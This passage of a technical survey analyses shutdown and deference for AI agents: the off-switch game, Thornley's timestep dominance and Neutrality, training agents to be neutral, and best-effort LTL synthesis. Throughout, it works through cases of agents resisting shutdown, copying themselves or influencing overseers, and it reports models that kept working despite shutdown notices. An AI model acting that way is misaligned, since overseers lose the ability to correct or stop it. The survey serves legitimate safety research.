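Finally, the agent can show the surviving options to a human. This works well when there are two options and the human knows something the agent doesn't, such as whether the folder is the only copy. It doesn't help if the agent considers a class of environments as broad as Leike and Hutter's, because then every policy survives. Asking also has drawbacks, as it does when the user is giving a talk, so the agent has to compare it with the other acts. Whether the agent will ask, and then accept an unexpected answer or an instruction to shut down, depends on what it believes about the person.

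## When the agent is unsure what it should want: deferring and accepting shutdown

An agent can know exactly what its actions will do and still not know which results its user wants. A decision table can represent this uncertainty too, if its states are the possible objectives.

Suppose an agent sorts a user's e-mail. Its designer knows how many minutes each policy saves and how many important messages it buries, but not how much the user minds losing a message. Each buried message is as bad for the user as losing w minutes, where w is somewhere between 1 and 10.

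| Policy | Minutes saved | Messages buried | Return if w = 1 | Return if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 4 | 26 | −10 |
| Careful | 20 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Timid | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In any Markov decision process with uncertain rewards, a policy's return is linear in the rewards. It is the sum of the rewards for each action in each position, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there. Because Careful beats Timid at both ends of the range, linearity means it also beats Timid everywhere in between. Fast is best when w is below 10/3, and Careful is best above that.

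Regan and Boutilier (2010) used this structure in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. They called a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the uncertainty set. This is slightly looser than admissibility, because a policy that is optimal only at the edge of the set may tie there with one that does better elsewhere. To find a policy's largest regret, the planner only needs to compare it with the nondominated policies, because one of them is optimal for each possible reward function. Regan and Boutilier found that using even a small part of the nondominated set closely approximated minimax regret and made the computation much faster.

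In the e-mail example, only Fast and Careful can be the best rival. Careful's largest regret is 7 and Fast's is 20. An agent that picks Fast with probability 7/27 and Careful otherwise reduces the largest regret to about 5.2.

An expected-utility maximizer that can learn nothing more about w acts as if it were certain that w equals its expected value. If the agent thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 10, each policy's average return equals its return at w = 5.5, so the agent acts as if w were 5.5. Its uncertainty about the objective affects its behavior only if it can learn more before it acts, for example by letting a person overrule it.

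### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study when an assistant has reason to let a person switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) restates the game before extending it. An assistant is considering an action worth u to the user. It can act at once for a payoff of u, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by waiting while the user either permits the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant and the user receive the same payoff, but only the user knows u.

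A rational user permits the action when u is positive and refuses when it is negative, so deferring yields the larger of u and 0. The table gives the value of deferring for an action worth either 10 or −10, both with a rational user and with one who decides wrongly 10 percent of the time.

| Choice | u = 10 | u = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a user who never errs | 10 | 0 |
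| Defer to a user who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −1 |

If the user never errs, deferring does as well as the better of the other two choices in each column, so it weakly dominates both. An agent that gives some probability to each column will therefore defer, however confident it is about u.

The agent's reason for deferring may be very weak, though. If it is 99 percent sure that u is 10, deferring is worth only 0.1 more than acting, so it would act without asking if the question were even slightly annoying. If asking lowers the payoff by any amount, deferring no longer dominates, because acting does better when u is 10 and switching off does better when u is −10. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown the game's main results require free feedback.

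Deferring also stops being dominant if the user sometimes errs. Suppose the user makes the wrong choice one time in ten. If u is 10, the user permits the action nine times in ten, so deferring yields 9 on average. If u is −10, the user permits it one time in ten, so deferring yields −1 on average. Acting is now best when u is 10, and switching off is best when u is −10. No lottery over those two does as well as deferring in both cases, so all three choices are undominated.

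Let p be the agent's probability that u is 10. The expected utility is 20p − 10 for acting, 10p − 1 for deferring, and 0 for switching off. An expected-utility maximizer therefore defers when p is between 10 and 90 percent. More generally, if the user's error rate is e, it defers when p is between e and 1 − e, a range that disappears when the user does no better than a coin flip. An agent using minimax regret also defers, because the maximum regret is 1 for deferring and 10 for each of the other choices. An agent using maximin switches itself off.

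An agent that is 95 percent sure of itself will bypass a user who is right 90 percent of the time. If its confidence is justified, this is better for the user under the game's payoffs. But an overconfident agent does the same, and admissibility can't be used to tell the two agents apart because it allows acting at any p above zero.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant that learns the user's utility from examples of the user's choices, some of them mistaken. They prove that an assistant with no uncertainty about the utility never does best by deferring to a user who makes mistakes, because it would make the right choice itself and the user's mistakes could only lower the payoff. In their 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, an assistant that kept only a best estimate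 of the utility never deferred, whereas assistants that kept a probability distribution sometimes did.

Benavoli and colleagues then model the user as having several utilities with no fixed weights between them, such as one for accuracy and one for brevity. People who rate answers for training language models usually have to pick one of two, even when neither seems better. If they settle such cases with weights that vary from one comparison to the next, even a rater with consistent aims will look error-prone, and the assistant will have less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues want people to be able to report that two options are incomparable, and they state that deferring to a rational user is then never dominated.

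That is true within each state, but it can fail on average. Suppose an action would change the two scores by either 10 and −1 or −1 and 10, with equal probability. The user sees a trade-off either way and keeps things as they are, so deferring always yields 0 on both scores. Acting yields an average of 4.5 on both. As with the coin flip and Hedge, whether deferring is dominated depends on whether we compare average scores.

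### When each side has private information

In the original game, the user knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and illustrate the consequences with an assistant that deletes files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code for deleting the files. The code is compatible with only one version, which is equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The payoff for not running the code is 0, and the payoffs for running it are as follows.

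| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. Permission is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The overall average is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The user can keep refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on 2.0, and the average rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

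Admissibility actually forbids constant deferring here if the user's responses are fixed in that way. Running legacy code at once pays 3 instead of 0 on version 1.0 and makes no difference in the other three cases, so it weakly dominates asking every time. (Asking every time can survive if the assistant is unsure how the user will respond. A user who agreed only on version 1.0 would block the legacy code exactly where it fails.)

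If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it can report everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to what the user knows.

Giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often when both play optimally. Opening a limited communication channel between them can do the same. But more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff, so how often an assistant defers is a poor measure of how well it serves the user. These results assume a rational user, free feedback and a single decision.

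### Choosing without regard to shutdown time

The assistant defers in these games because it shares the user's payoff. But training might give an agent a different goal. The user's objection would then give the agent no information relevant to that goal, and shutdown would stop the agent from pursuing it further. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, looks for a condition under which even such an agent would not resist shutdown.

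Thornley proposes that agents should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's existence, and its length is the time until shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines these preferences by the agent's behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

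Ordinary indifference would be too fragile for this purpose. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 coins and a long one with 5 will prefer the long one as soon as it offers 6. Under Thornley's condition, the agent still has no preference between the two if the long one offers 600. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. (Such preferences can lead to choices that are dominated in combination, although *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that they don't have to.)

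Outside a laboratory, an agent rarely gets to choose its exact shutdown time. Its options only make some times more likely than others. For these choices Thornley adds a second principle, timestep dominance. Option X timestep-dominates option Y if two conditions hold:

- for every possible shutdown time, X has at least as high an expected total utility as Y, given shutdown at that time;
- for some shutdown time, X has a higher one.

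Both options must give some probability to each of the times compared. The agent then prefers X to Y, regardless of how the options affect the chances of early and late shutdown.

Suppose an agent can spend a little effort on making its off switch harder to reach.

| Option | Payoff if shutdown is early | Payoff if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
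| Don't resist | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Resist | 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.05 | 4.7 |

An expected-utility maximizer resists, because giving up 0.1 makes the better column much more likely. Timestep dominance rules out resisting, because not resisting yields more in both columns.

This resembles a table of acts and states, with shutdown times as the states, except that the designer deliberately breaks the first section's condition that the act must not influence the state. An agent that compares only within columns has no reason to give anything up to move from one column to another, which resisting shutdown usually requires.

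### Resistance that costs nothing

If resisting had no downside, it would yield utilities of 1 and 5, the same as not resisting. Neither option would timestep-dominate the other, so the rule would allow both. The agent would need a further rule to decide, and one candidate Thornley mentions is to maximize expected utility among the remaining options. An agent with that rule would resist, because resisting would have an expected utility of 4.8, compared with 3 for not resisting.

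Thornley answers that resistance always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. If so, some way of not resisting always timestep-dominates resisting. This is plausible when resistance is a separate activity, like guarding a switch, but less so when the same step also helps with the task. Copying itself to a second server might lower an agent's payoff by 0.1 if shutdown comes early but leave it with more computing power if shutdown comes late. If the payoffs from copying were 0.9 and 5.3 in those two cases, the rule would again not settle whether the agent should copy itself.

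Thornley's more recent work relies on a condition called Neutrality, under which an agent never gives up something it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Its verdicts are close to those of timestep dominance, but timestep dominance compares expected total utilities, while Neutrality uses whatever preferences the agent has between options once the shutdown time is given. Thornley proposed training agents to obey timestep dominance directly, but derives Neutrality from the equal-length condition and other assumptions about competent agents.

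A stronger version, Neutrality+, also decides between options when each is better for some shutdown time. Cullen and colleagues define it as a rule on which the agent adds up each option's expected utilities over all possible shutdown times, without weighting them by probability, and picks the option with the highest sum. The table applies each rule to three kinds of resistance. Not resisting always gives utilities of 1 and 5 for the two shutdown times, measured on the same scale.

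| Payoffs from resisting (early, late) | Expected utility | Timestep dominance | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 4.9 | resist | don't resist | don't resist (5.8 against 6) |
| 1, 5 | resist | silent | silent (6 against 6) |
| 0.9, 5.3 | resist | silent | resist (6.2 against 6) |

Neutrality+ can require an agent to resist shutdown when resisting has a useful by-product, such as extra computing power. The agent acts to get the computing power and would take the same step if it had no effect on shutdown, but the step still makes the agent harder for the user to shut down.

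Learning can also raise the late payoffs the agent expects. If it resists and is still running much later, it has evidence that it is good at getting its way, which might raise its estimate of the late payoff from 4.9 to 6. The rule then no longer forbids resistance. This effect should shrink as the agent becomes surer of its abilities. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay asked whose expectations the rule is supposed to use, and thought that relying on the agent's own beliefs would make training even harder. The commenter also suspected, without much confidence, that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple an agent.

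### Why such an agent is reckless

Timestep dominance can also make an agent less careful. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that values only money can work honestly or steal. Stealing earns 2 at the first step instead of 1 but will probably get the agent shut down right after. If it isn't shut down, its later earnings are the same either way. For any given shutdown time, stealing earns 1 more, so it timestep-dominates working. An expected-utility maximizer would work honestly, because it would count the probable loss of later income.

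Thornley argues that any agent that accepts shutdown must share this flaw. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down. It can keep earning, which pays 2 now with a high risk of shutdown, or disable the switch, which pays 1 now with a low risk. The money and probabilities are the same as for stealing and working, so an agent that considers nothing else must treat both pairs alike. If it avoids stealing because it wants to keep running, it will also disable the switch.

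Because the agent doesn't resist, people can shut it down and retrain it. If retraining reduces the payoff of stealing from 2 to 0, then working timestep-dominates stealing, and leaving the switch alone still dominates disabling it. This remedy works only after someone has noticed the theft, and it cannot undo permanent harm.

The agent can still make sensible long-term plans. If investing pays 0 now and 10 at every later step, while spending pays 1 now and nothing afterwards, neither option dominates, so the agent is free to invest. It can also look after itself. Thornley counts only a shutdown signal as shutdown, so getting hit by a car lowers the agent's payoff without changing the trajectory's length. The agent therefore has a reason to wait before crossing the road.

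### Training agents to be neutral

To produce the equal-length condition, researchers run an agent many times in the same environment, without letting it remember earlier runs, and reduce the reward for trajectory lengths it has chosen too often. On run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in that length.

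Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the first run was long. On the second run, another long trajectory multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.05. Alternating would earn more reward, but the agent can't remember which length it chose last time, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible within that length.

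In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. first tested this on simple agents that collected coins on a grid, where a button delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks, trained with either PPO or A2C, two standard algorithms, and to grids the agents had not seen in training. They measured usefulness as the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in the episode length it chose. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing evenly between two.

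| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The new reward made agents more useful as well as more neutral, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that random choices reduce overfitting. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on text versions of the task. Out of 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best short trajectory 564 times and the best long one 436 times. When trained with an ordinary reward, it chose the long one every time.

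Choosing at random between lengths is meant to make an agent safe, so that it never resists shutdown when resisting would require giving something up. In the first test of this, models could avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and the new training reduced how often they did so from 91 to 47 percent. That result is hard to interpret, because a model that had only learned to choose at random would influence the overseer about 50 percent of the time.

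A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test with two larger models. In each of 500 prompts, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each shutdown time, as in the worked example above. The training prompts contained no such gambles.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
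|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% → 29.7% | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% → 22.7% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

Both averages ended well below 50 percent, so the models had learned to do more than choose at random. When influencing shutdown had no downside, Qwen became nearly indifferent, as expected from a rule that doesn't specify a choice in that case. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised the score for every shutdown time.

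Timestep dominance requires the remaining probabilities of resisting to be zero, and they are still far from it. A model that resists 29.7 percent of the time has only about a 3 percent chance of never resisting in ten independent opportunities. Always picking the most likely answer would remove nearly all the resistance in this test, but it would also remove the random choice between lengths that the training was meant to produce.

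In the discussion below the results, someone asked whether such an agent might create other agents to resist shutdown on its behalf. The person who replied, apparently one of the researchers, conceded that the condition alone doesn't rule this out, but added that exact copies would also be neutral and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to keep its helpers secret.

These tests all used grids or multiple-choice prompts. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method closer to ordinary use, which inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent's work. The agent can then stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the request came from its operator.

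### Whether agents need a special rule

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem is as hard as this work assumes. Thorstad examines existing arguments that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will stop, when asked, before causing an existential catastrophe, and thinks each one lacks an important premise.

One argument for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown is that survival helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Another argument relies on experiments. In the most thorough one Thorstad discusses, thirteen models worked through math problems after learning that a later step would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept going between 88 and 95 percent of the time.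 An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rates to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a separate study, explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models.

Thorstad concludes that much of this behavior came from unclear instructions in a harmless task. That is a fair reading of this experiment, but the models date from 2025. A model that obeys perfectly clear instructions may also still be dangerous if the instructions it receives in real use are less clear.

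Thornley has also proved that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that can influence its own off switch will prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and cause a press if it prefers what happens with one. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. An agent may still comply once asked, as a dog may drop something foul when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

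The request matters partly because it is evidence, as in the off-switch game. The agent in the earlier example expects 3 if it doesn't resist and 4.7 if it does. Suppose a user's urgent request convinces it that continuing until the late shutdown carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of 100, in place of the usual payoff. The late payoffs then fall to −5.5 without resistance and about −5.6 with it. Not resisting is now worth −2.25 and resisting about −5.3, so even an expected-utility maximizer doesn't resist.

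This works only if the agent's utility includes the harm the user is worried about. An agent that values only paperclips will update its beliefs and carry on. Cullen and colleagues present neutrality as a backstop for this case, in which alignment has failed. Thorstad replies that even if agents sometimes do what we don't want, it takes a separate argument to show that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how badly training is likely to go wrong, which dominance reasoning can't help us determine.

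Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about situations unlike anything in training. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Swapping two rewards in any such function that favors shutdown gives another that favors staying on, so an agent with enough ways of staying on is unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models clearly carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

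Thorstad's last objection is about what an agent gives up by being neutral. He compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either be jailed for not paying or he won't, and that in both cases he would rather have kept the money, so he shouldn't pay. The dodger ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent also ignores its influence over how long it runs. If it can collect 2 coins in a short trajectory or 100 in a long one, it still picks each half the time, for an average of 51 coins instead of 100. It gets a perfect usefulness score anyway, because the score counts only the coins available in the chosen length.

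Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that, when every shutdown time has some probability, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like someone who is certain they can't affect when they will die, rather than choosing at random. Such a person can still save and plan. They have not yet tested whether trained agents behave this way.

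The tax-dodger comparison is accurate, but the behavior it describes is what makes the agent safe. An agent that took its influence over shutdown into account would collect more coins, but it would also resist shutdown in the worked example. A designer can avoid some of the loss in coins by letting people set the running time, so that the agent never has to choose it.

### Putting the shutdown command first

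Benavoli and colleagues propose keeping the agent's interest in shutdown and giving it absolute priority. They begin with a user whose utility is the sum of two parts, one for whether the assistant shuts down and one for the task. If the first part is fixed, the assistant will always lean toward shutting down or always toward staying on. To obey both a command to shut down and a command to stay on, it needs a utility that depends on which command the user has given, with a bonus for complying.

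The bonus has to exceed anything the assistant could gain from its task by disobeying. If disobedience can gain at most 10 points on one task, a bonus of 11 is enough. But if ignoring a single command lets the assistant finish three tasks, it can gain 30 points, and a bonus of 11 is too small. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite one would make all obedient options equally good, so the assistant would have no reason to do its task well.

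The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The assistant first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and considers the task only to break ties. This violates the Archimedean axiom of standard utility theory, which is roughly the assumption that enough of a smaller good can always outweigh a larger one. Lexicographic utility also requires an assistant that has received the command to comply even when disobeying has no downside, whereas timestep dominance would not settle that choice.

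Absolute priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and therefore can't drive to fetch coffee, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier to handle, since the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an assistant might miss a shutdown command, and if it could make that slightly less likely by checking its connection once more, giving shutdown commands strict priority would make it keep checking and never start the task.

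In the model, the user's command is also fixed before the assistant chooses. The assistant earns the same top score for obeying "stay on" as for obeying "shut down", so only the task breaks the tie. If it could influence which command the user gives, it would favor whichever allowed more progress on the task, usually "stay on". Timestep dominance covers the stage before the command, because it removes the motive to sacrifice anything to make a shutdown command less likely. An agent could use timestep dominance until the shutdown command arrives and lexical priority afterwards, but it could still discourage the command in any way that required no sacrifice.

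## Computing best-effort strategies for goals written in logic

If a designer can state a goal exactly in advance, an algorithm can find an undominated strategy without using probabilities. Each run of the system either meets the goal or misses it, so the only payoffs are 1 and 0.

In reactive synthesis, the designer writes down a goal and an assumption about the environment. An algorithm then builds a strategy that meets the goal against every environment that keeps to the assumption, or reports that no such strategy exists. Designers usually write both in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For example, the formula

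G (request → F grant)

means that at every moment (G), if there is a request, there is a grant then or later (F). Other operators refer to the next moment (X) or require one thing to hold until another happens (U). LTL describes runs that go on forever. A variant called LTLf describes runs that end, which suits tasks such as delivering a package.

Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach a room whose only entrance is a door that a person may hold shut. The hall also leads to a closet with no exit. At each step the robot can try the door, wait or enter the closet, and the person either holds the door shut or lets it open. The goal is F room, and the assumption describes the building, including the closet's lack of an exit.

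Most people would let the robot through, but ordinary synthesis returns no strategy because the person might hold the door shut forever.

### Best-effort, winning and dominant strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) proposed an alternative in *Best-Effort Synthesis*. The states are the environment strategies that satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. A best-effort strategy is undominated, meaning that no other strategy achieves the goal in all the same states and at least one more. (Papers on synthesis say "strictly dominates" for weak dominance.) Entering the closet at once is not a best-effort strategy, because it never gets the robot to the room, while trying the door at every step succeeds if the person ever lets it open.

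Every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort, as De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so a designer who asks for a best-effort strategy keeps any guarantee that ordinary synthesis would have provided. If only a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. A best-effort strategy always exists, even when there is no winning or dominant strategy.

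### Testing a strategy one history at a time

There are infinitely many strategies and environments, so an algorithm can't compare them all directly. Instead, it can check what a strategy does after each history, meaning each finite sequence of moves. A history has one of three values:

- +1 if the agent can force success from there;
- −1 if success is no longer possible;
- 0 if success depends on the environment.

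Each strategy also has a value at every history it can reach. The value is +1 if the strategy succeeds from there in every environment the assumption allows, −1 if it fails in all of them, and 0 otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when, at every history it can reach, its value equals the history's value.

| Where the robot is | Value | What a best-effort strategy does |
|---|---|---|
| Room | +1 | anything, since it has met the goal |
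| Hall | 0 | keeps success possible |
| Closet | −1 | never gets here |

The easy half of the proof starts with a strategy that falls short at some history. We replace its behavior from then on with that of a strategy that attains the history's value. The new strategy does better from that history and behaves the same everywhere else, so it dominates the old one.

For the other half, suppose strategy A attains the value of every history it can reach, but a rival B succeeds in some environment where A fails. In that environment, A and B first act differently after some history h. The value of h can't be −1, because B succeeds from there, and it can't be +1, because then A would have succeeded too. So it is 0, which means that from h, A succeeds in some environment and B fails in another. Since A and B make different moves at h, we can build a single environment that behaves like the first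 after A's move and like the second after B's. A succeeds there and B fails, so B doesn't dominate A. The buddy environments in Leike and Hutter's proof use the same idea.

A strategy can count as best-effort under this test even if it is very slow. A robot that gives up after a thousand attempts fails, because the person might have opened the door on the next one. But a robot that waits a week between attempts passes, because success always remains possible and the goal sets no deadline.

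A similar test identifies dominant strategies. At every history with value 0 where it is the agent's turn, every move except the one the strategy prescribes must rule out success. The robot has no dominant strategy, because waiting in the hall does not rule out success. If it couldn't wait, trying the door at every step would be dominant.

The rule also doesn't choose between two uncertain routes. Suppose the hall instead leads to two one-way corridors, each with a different person behind a door at the end. Either door might stay shut, so both routes have value 0 and both are best-effort, even if one person is known to be far more helpful. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin note that a designer can settle such cases by adding an assumption that excludes one of the environments.

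De Giacomo and colleagues use the same distinction to define when an agent has an excuse for a bad outcome. An agent is passively responsible if a different strategy would have prevented the outcome in the environment it faced. It is inexcusably responsible if that alternative also dominates the strategy it chose. A robot that enters the closet while the person is holding the door open has no excuse. If a robot takes the east corridor and finds its door shut, when the west door would have opened, it is passively responsible but has an excuse.

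### Solving two games on the same board

The algorithm of Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. For an LTLf goal φ and assumption E, it has five steps.

1. It translates the formulas "not E", "if E then φ" and "E and φ" into finite automata. An automaton reads a run one step at a time, and its current position records everything about the past that matters to the formula. Combining the three automata gives the board for the games.
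2. It solves an adversarial game to find the positions from which the agent can force "if E then φ" whatever the environment does.
3. It finds the positions from which the environment can keep to E whatever the agent does, and removes the environment's moves that might lead out of them.
4. On the restricted board, it solves a cooperative game to find the positions from which the agent and the environment can achieve "E and φ" together.
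5. It returns a strategy that follows the adversarial solution wherever the agent can force success and the cooperative solution everywhere else.

Both games work backward from the positions where the agent has succeeded. If W is the set of positions found so far, the adversarial game adds every position where

some action leads into W for every response by the environment,

and the cooperative game adds every position where

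some action leads into W for at least one response.

Each game repeats its step until there is nothing left to add.

In the robot example, both games start from the room, which is the goal. The adversarial game adds no other locations, because the person can hold the door shut at every attempt. The cooperative game adds the hall, because trying the door leads to the room if the person lets it open, but it never adds the closet. The resulting strategy is to try the door whenever the robot is in the hall. This is more useful than some other best-effort strategies, such as waiting a week between attempts, because working backward from the goal finds a shortest route.

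Suppose the designer also assumes that the person never holds the door shut for more than three steps in a row. A robot that tries the door at every step will then get in by the fourth, so the hall becomes a winning position in the adversarial game and trying at every step becomes a winning strategy. A robot that tries only every tenth step no longer makes a best effort, because the person could keep to the assumption and still hold the door shut at those steps.

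The idea of combining the two games predates the 2021 algorithm. Bloem and colleagues describe how Faella used a winning strategy where one exists and a cooperative strategy elsewhere, for a class of goals without a separate assumption. The 2021 algorithm adds the assumption. For LTL goals, whose runs never end, it uses the same approach with a more complicated kind of automaton.

### Why best effort costs no more in the worst case

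Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in the class 2EXPTIME. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. With p(n) = n, the bound rises from about 4.3 billion for n = 5 to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

Ordinary synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, and nearly all of its worst-case running time goes into translating formulas into automata, which can have a doubly exponential number of positions. Once the game board is built from these automata, an algorithm can solve both LTLf games in time proportional to the board's size, so adding the cooperative game doesn't change the complexity class. Best-effort synthesis can't be in an easier class than ordinary synthesis, because it finds a winning strategy whenever one exists.

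The paper, subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", improves on an earlier upper bound of 4EXPTIME, which has two more levels of exponentials. The earlier bound came from a natural way of writing the problem in a more general logic.

### Keeping the assumption separate from the goal

In ordinary synthesis, designers can merge the assumption E into the goal φ and look for a strategy that guarantees "if E then φ". Bloem and colleagues point out that such a strategy can succeed by making E false. In their example, a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured can keep the promise by injuring a player.

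Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin rule out this trick by accepting only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. "No player gets injured" doesn't qualify, because the coach can violate it. But even with a suitable assumption, merging it into the goal gives the wrong result for best-effort strategies.

In one possible environment, the person never opens the door, but an exit appears in the closet if the robot goes in. If the robot enters the closet, the assumption E is false, so "if E then φ" is true. If it keeps trying the door, E holds but the robot never reaches the room, so "if E then φ" is false. For the merged goal, then, no strategy that stays out of the closet dominates every strategy that goes in. A robot following a best-effort strategy could therefore walk into a closet that has no exit.

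Their own example is the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, who has to load cargo and will be dismantled for stopping while boxes are waiting. Under the merged goal, loading nothing can be part of a best-effort strategy, even though the assumption guarantees that C-3PO will then be dismantled. Their algorithm avoids this problem by comparing strategies only in environments that satisfy the assumption.

### How the tools perform

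The worst-case bound applies to the hardest formulas and doesn't show how long typical ones take. To find out, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu built a tool called BeSyft, which they describe in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023). It represents sets of positions as Boolean functions, so it can process many positions at once instead of listing them. For instance, ten Boolean variables can label 1,024 positions.

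The researchers tested three versions on a game with a binary counter. The environment decides when to request an increment, and the agent can grant or ignore each request. The agent's goal is to set every bit to 1, and the environment is assumed to make at least K requests in a row at some point. They tried 100 combinations, with up to 10 bits and K up to 10, on a laptop with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. No version could solve games with more than 8 bits.

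| Version | Formulas translated | Board for the games | 8-bit games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 3 | product of three automata | times out from K = 8 |
| Explicit-compositional | 2 | product of three automata built from two | times out from K = 8 |
| Symbolic-compositional | 2 | product of two automata | solves all ten |

An 8-bit counter that starts at zero needs 255 increments, far more than the assumption guarantees, so ordinary synthesis would return no strategy for these games.

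The fastest version translates only the goal and the assumption, then defines all three games on one board by changing which positions count as success. It was orders of magnitude faster than the other two versions, even though it doesn't shrink the combined board. It spent most of its time translating the formulas and less than 10 percent on the cooperative game. On some instances it was faster than ordinary synthesis, which translated "if E then φ" as a single formula.

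In planning problems the assumption is often much larger than the goal, because it has to describe how the whole world works. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) therefore presents a second tool by the same three researchers, BeSyftP, which uses the planner's model of actions and their possible results directly instead of first rewriting it as a formula. The worst-case time is then doubly exponential in the size of the goal but only singly exponential in the size of the model.

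Their example is a robot building an arch of blocks next to a person who can also move them. The robot has no winning strategy because the person can always take the arch apart. In a sample run, the robot places two blocks and the person adds a third. The robot then does nothing for a turn, and the person removes one of the robot's blocks. The robot puts the block back, the person adds another, and the robot finishes the arch. The idle turn is consistent with best effort because the person might have placed the next block, so a cooperative strategy can leave work to someone who has no obligation to do it.

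For the measurements, the robot had to place objects in a line, again with no winning strategy. The time limit was 1,200 seconds.

| Task | Older method | BeSyftP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 object | up to 6 locations | up to 1,000 locations |
| 6 objects | not solved | up to 10 locations |

BeSyftP handles added locations much better than added objects because locations enlarge only the model, while objects also lengthen the goal. The older method already timed out with three objects. Checking only for a winning strategy took 20 to 25 percent less time than BeSyftP, and BeSyftP took 10 to 15 percent longer than solving the cooperative game alone. That is little extra time for a usable strategy, although each tool's results come from a single family of artificial problems.

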